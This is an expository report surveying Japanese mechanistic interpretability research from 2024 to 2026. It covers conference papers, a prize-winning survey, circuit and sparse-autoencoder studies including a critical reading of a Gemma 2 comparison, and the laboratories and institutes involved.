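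In *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) extended a copying task from earlier research into an in-context meta-learning task and examined the model's circuits as it learned. Earlier work had linked induction heads to a single sudden change during training, but this model went through several phases, and a different circuit emerged in each. They connect these circuits with several known phenomena in large language models, but the experiment used an artificial task, so it doesn't show that a large model goes through the same phases.

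The fourth talk was about the Kanizsa figure, an optical illusion in which dark discs with wedges cut out of them face one another, and people see the edges of a triangle or square that nobody drew. Researchers have linked such edges to predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input, with later stages sending predictions back to earlier ones.

Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Reverse-engineering the Kanizsa Illusion* that the illusion also occurs in vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process the patches as tokens. These networks are feedforward, meaning that information never returns to an earlier layer. The researchers studied how the illusion forms by using a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to track how the network's predictions change from layer to layer. The logit lens is a similar technique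 for text.

If the result holds up, a system can produce the illusion without feedback. This challenges the usual account, but it doesn't show that brains produce it without feedback, because two systems can produce the same effect in different ways. Takatsuki and colleagues themselves ask how far models and living things share mechanisms.

Hiroto Otake of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology gave the third talk, on joint work by eight researchers from five institutions. Tota Abe of the University of Tokyo gave the last one, on work with Namgi Han and Yusuke Miyao.

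### The survey and its prize

Aoki, Takatsuki and Minegishi (2025) wrote their survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, because the field was growing quickly without a common framework. Researchers used their own concepts and methods, and the word "mechanistic" had no clear definition.

According to the survey, mechanistic interpretability differs from related approaches both technically and culturally. Mechanistic researchers try to work out a model's causal structure from the bottom up, which saliency maps, SHAP and probes don't do. People usually discuss the work in connection with AI alignment, and often publish it on blogs and other open platforms.

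Saphra and Wiegreffe had drawn a similar distinction in 2024. The technical half of the distinction is not entirely clear-cut, and Aoki and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that mechanistic researchers also use the older methods. The Othello-GPT study, for example, began with probes.

The survey first covers methods that observe a network, then methods that intervene on it. The simplest way to observe a neuron is to collect the images that activate it most strongly. If they all show baseballs, the neuron might detect baseballs or only their stripes. A researcher can then optimise an image to excite the neuron as much as possible, which helps to separate what the neuron responds to from what tends to appear alongside it. Neither method shows how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output. Finding that out requires an intervention such as activation patching.

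Aoki and colleagues name two sources of theoretical limits. One is that a model's concepts may become less like human ones as its performance improves. They cite evidence that AlphaZero learned chess concepts differently from people. If a network's real parts match no human concept, researchers could find the right parts and still be unable to label them. The study with four grandmasters treated the same gap as an opportunity, because people might learn the concepts they lack.

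The other source is self-repair, which seems less fundamental because path patching can largely get around it.

The survey draws on neuroscience and physics. Neuroscientists distinguish levels of explanation, such as what a system computes and which algorithm it uses. Physicists can analyse networks with the tools of physics, or train a network on physical data and examine it for the law it has learned. The slides end by comparing natural science, which uses laws to predict phenomena, with deep learning research, which starts with accurate predictions and looks for the laws behind them.

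A year later, with Yufeng Zhao of the research institute RIKEN as a fourth author, the paper won JSAI's 40th anniversary best paper award. Tohoku NLP Group announced the award on 15 July in *JSAI 40th Anniversary Best Paper Award* (2026), and RIKEN's notice is dated 22 July, but the award came earlier. Nishimoto and Takatsuki's crowdfunding page, *AIが見る世界を理解して、人間とAIが共に生きる未来を実現したい!*, lists the prize money under 10 June, the day of JSAI's *40th Anniversary ceremony (video streaming)* (2026). In June, Takatsuki expected the paper to appear in the July issue of the society's journal.

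According to RIKEN AIP (2026), several committee members reviewed each submission before a selection committee decided, and originality carried particular weight. Originality is a demanding standard for a survey. Part of this survey's value is that it covers the field's recent progress comprehensively in Japanese, as Takatsuki points out, while the works it cites are mostly in English.

### Other JSAI papers

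JSAI (2026) ran the next conference in Gunma and online from 8 to 12 June. There is no firm evidence that it had a session devoted to mechanistic interpretability, but related papers appeared in sessions on other themes.

JSAI's *OS-49* (2026) combined talks on social norms, belief change and AI safety. One of its five organisers, Yusuke Hayashi, was from the AI Alignment Network. Miyanishi, who had helped organise the Osaka session, spoke at OS-49 about work with Tetsuro Morimura on local and global features in the way a Hierarchical Reasoning Model explores mazes. In JSAI's general session *AI and Society* (2026), Nobuhiro Yamaguchi of the company Recruit presented a study that used linear probes to investigate occupational bias in the embeddings (vector representations of text) of financial language models.

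A third paper came from linguistics. People can describe a position relative to themselves ("on my left") or relative to the surroundings ("north of the station"). Yasuhiro Kondo subtracted the average vector for one kind of description from the average for the other, and found that the difference gave a linear axis in text embeddings. According to the abstract on J-STAGE (2026), the distinction is also linear in CLIP's shared space for text and images, and in DINO's image embeddings. This is evidence that all three kinds of embeddings contain the distinction, but it doesn't show that the models use it.

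Interpretability papers had also appeared outside the dedicated session in 2025. The poster *Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder features focusing on topics in sentences* grouped SAE latents by how often they were active together. The groups looked coherent on a two-dimensional map but matched the topics of the texts only to a limited degree, so such a map is not enough to show that groups of latents correspond to topics.

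Two other posters were about how a model judges whether it knows something. Sato et al. (2025), in *Internal Representations of Familiarity Judgments in Language Models*, found that the information needed for this judgement enters the model's representations when it learns a fact, and that activations differ between facts the model judges familiar and unfamiliar. Tanaka et al. (2025), in *Analysis of Internal Representations of Knowledge with Expressions of Familiarity*, report that a model stores this information separately depending on which expressions of familiarity appear in its training text and where they appear. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names switch off, which suggests that commercial models make a similar judgement.

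In a poster presented on the afternoon before OS-32, Miyanishi criticised the field for looking only inside the model. Miyanishi (2025) argues in *Introducing Extrinsic Causality for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the causal structure of the problem also shapes what happens in the network. The paper's example is detecting hateful memes, where a picture and a caption that are harmless separately can be hateful together. Miyanishi used three kinds of transformer to estimate how a bias from pretraining affects both the whole process and a hypothetical case in which only part of the attention matrix causes the output.

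### One model with and without extra Japanese

The Association for Natural Language Processing publishes the papers of its annual meeting without peer review. At the March 2026 meeting, Yusuke Fukasawa of Commune, which runs a service for online communities, asked whether extra training in Japanese changes how a model works inside. *日本語追加学習は LLMの内部表現をロバストにするか* (Fukasawa, 2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B that differ only in this extra training. Fukasawa then trained both to identify which of 107 Japanese communities a post came from, using 280 posts from each community.

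To find the circuits, Fukasawa took 1,000 pairs of similar posts from different communities and patched the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time. A layer's output counted as part of the circuit if patching it recovered, on average, at least 1% of the difference in the right answer's logit. Fukasawa also trained an SAE on each layer of both models, set 20 latents closely linked to a community to zero, and measured the drop in recall, the share of that community's posts the model recognised. Setting 20 random latents to zero changed accuracy by at most 0.1%.

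| Measure | With extra Japanese | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Classification score (macro F1, out of 100) | 84.2 | 83.5 |
| Layer outputs in the circuit, out of 52 | 28 | 13 |
| Latents strongly linked to at least one community | 1,490 | 904 |
| Fall in recall, each model's most affected layer | 58.1 points | 74.2 points |
| Fall in recall, layer 22 in both models | 67.9 points | 74.2 points |
| Latents left after removing those for another spelling (top 20) | 58% | 50% |

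The two versions do the task about equally well, but the one with extra Japanese training uses more layers. Its circuit runs from the first layer to the last, while the other version's begins at layer 16. Fukasawa concludes that extra training may encourage more robust representations, in which several latents can substitute for one another.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Neither circuit alone retained more than 10.5% of its model's accuracy, and removing either one reduced accuracy by less than 10%. By comparison, the circuit for Mary and John achieved 87% of its model's performance. Patching these layers has some effect, but this doesn't explain how either model recognises a community.

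The recall results also depend heavily on one of the seven communities tested. When layer 22 is used for both models, the gap between them shrinks from 16 points to 6. The community about cars accounts for all of the remaining 6 points, because recall there fell by 20 points in the model with extra Japanese and by 92.5 in the model without it. Averaged over the other six communities, recall fell slightly more in the model with extra Japanese, by 76 points against 71.

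The last row comes from a test of different spellings of the same concept. A Japanese writer can refer to a meeting as ミーティング, MTG or 会議, among others. For 50 such concepts, Fukasawa removed the latents that one spelling activated and counted how many of another spelling's latents remained. More remained in the version with extra Japanese, so the spellings activate more separate latents there. This could make the model robust, as Fukasawa argues, but a model that had not learned that two spellings mean the same thing would also use separate latents for them.

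Another paper at the conference, *大規模言語モデル内における文法回路と計算回路の重なり* by Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, examined whether language models use the same circuits for grammar and arithmetic. Neuroscientists similarly debate whether the brain handles grammar and other kinds of thinking in the same regions. Kisako and colleagues found circuits for judging grammar, parsing sentences and doing arithmetic, then measured how much they overlapped. The arithmetic circuit appeared to be separate from the grammar circuits. As with any such comparison, the overlap could depend on the criteria used to identify the circuits.

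### The research groups

The Matsuo-Iwasawa laboratory at the University of Tokyo, where Minegishi is a doctoral student, has studied circuits, SAEs and multilingual models. In *デコーダベースの事前学習済み言語モデルの多言語能力に関する分析* (2024), Kojima, Okimura and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to only one of six languages (English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese). Less than 5% of the neurons they found for one language overlapped with those for another, and most were in the first and last few layers. Changing these neurons' activations while the model generated text markedly changed the probability that the output would be in the chosen language.

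Minegishi (2026) has also written an overview for Japanese readers, *大規模言語モデルと機械論的解釈性*, which divides attempts to understand deep learning into three kinds, using in-context learning as the example. Theorists can prove how in-context learning works, but only under idealised assumptions. Others study models' behaviour, as biologists do with animals, and find that larger models are better at in-context learning. This approach works on realistic models but gives no exact account. Mechanistic researchers borrow controlled experiments and interventions from neuroscience to find the smallest circuit that performs in-context learning. Minegishi finds the mechanistic approach the most satisfying of the three and gives curiosity as a reason for pursuing it.

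In the overview, Minegishi also describes the field as hard to keep up with, because major trends last about a year, minor ones last a few months, and much of the newest work appears on blogs. Minegishi thinks enthusiasm for SAEs has cooled since 2025 and doubts that they should be the main tool, partly because finding a feature doesn't show that the model uses it. Reviewers increasingly respond to experiments on toy tasks with "so what?". Minegishi still thinks such tasks can reveal things that nothing else can, but advises designing them with a practical use in mind. Minegishi expects more work on reasoning models, what fine-tuning changes inside a model, and the mechanisms behind misaligned behaviour. *解釈可能性で切り拓く信頼できるAIの設計論* (Minegishi, 2026), a talk from later the same month, presents interpretability as a way to design trustworthy AI.

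Newcomers can also learn the basics in reading groups. Tawatsuji, a member of the laboratory, summarised a long English review of the field in the slides *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. In June 2026, a Japanese deep-learning reading group worked through the Mary and John circuit that Wang and colleagues published in 2022.

NII has a research and development centre for large language models, the LLMC. In slides from a talk published by the centre (NII LLMC, 2025), Yohei Oseki lists interpretability, generalisation and efficiency as the problems of large language models. Oseki, who works at the University of Tokyo, approaches these problems from linguistics.

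In one of Oseki's studies with NII researchers, *言語モデルにおける統語的長距離依存関係の内部操作*, Kimura, Oseki and Sugawara used activation patching to study how language models build four types of long-distance grammatical dependency. These dependencies link words that are far apart in a sentence, such as "which book" and "bought" in "Which book did Mary say that John bought?" Small models handled all four types with a common operation, while larger ones increasingly used different operations for different types. An explanation worked out on a small model may therefore be too simple for a larger one, at least for grammar.

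RIKEN and Tohoku University share several researchers. Kentaro Inui leads RIKEN's Natural Language Understanding Team and also has posts at Tohoku and at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. The team aims to understand generative AI mechanistically so that people can make it safe, fair and trustworthy. In 2024 it studied how language models represent numeric properties and how they bind pieces of information together (Inui, 2025, *Natural Language Understanding Team*). Its work in 2025 included studies of induction heads and "repetition neurons" (Inui, 2026, *Natural Language Understanding Team*).

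The team's other highlight that year was a joint study with NII and several universities on how a model learns two languages. Tatsuro Inaba, then at Kyoto University and NII, presented an early version in March 2025. In *スパースオートエンコーダを用いた大規模言語モデルのチェックポイント横断分析* (2025), Inaba, Inui and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each of several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training. Early in training, a latent might respond to "dog" only in English, while later one might respond to the word in both languages. Comparing the latents at different checkpoints shows when the bilingual ones appear.

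The model seemed to learn each language separately before learning how the two languages correspond. It also learned about individual tokens before more abstract concepts. Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, extended the comparison to different layers and model sizes. Shared representations were most common around the middle layers, and larger models had more of them. The representations that link the languages had a large effect on performance, which suggests the model uses them.

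This agrees well with the older result from the Matsuo-Iwasawa laboratory. If neurons for single languages are concentrated at the two ends of a network, shared meaning should be in the middle. The two studies used different methods, so their agreement is more convincing than a second SAE study would be. But latents vary so much between SAEs that it is hard to follow one across checkpoints, which makes the overall pattern more trustworthy than any claim about a single latent.

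Inaba presented the finished study in October 2025 at the 24th meeting of a Japanese study group on language models, and it appeared that year in the Findings of EMNLP, an international conference. Minegishi's study of in-context learning appeared in 2025 at both JSAI, a Japanese conference, and ICML, an international one. Japanese researchers can thus discuss their work in Japanese and still publish it internationally.

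The AI Alignment Network is a non-academic association connected to the field through people who also hold positions elsewhere. Takatsuki and two co-authors of the Kanizsa study belonged to both the network and Araya, a company. Takatsuki has since become a doctoral student at the University of Sussex and has crowdfunded a project with Shosuke Nishimoto of the University of Tokyo. The project applies behavioural experiments from cognitive science to AI systems to learn how they perceive the world and the passage of time, then uses interpretability to examine the mechanisms. According to their crowdfunding page, 238 supporters pledged about 1.9 million yen, almost twice the original target.
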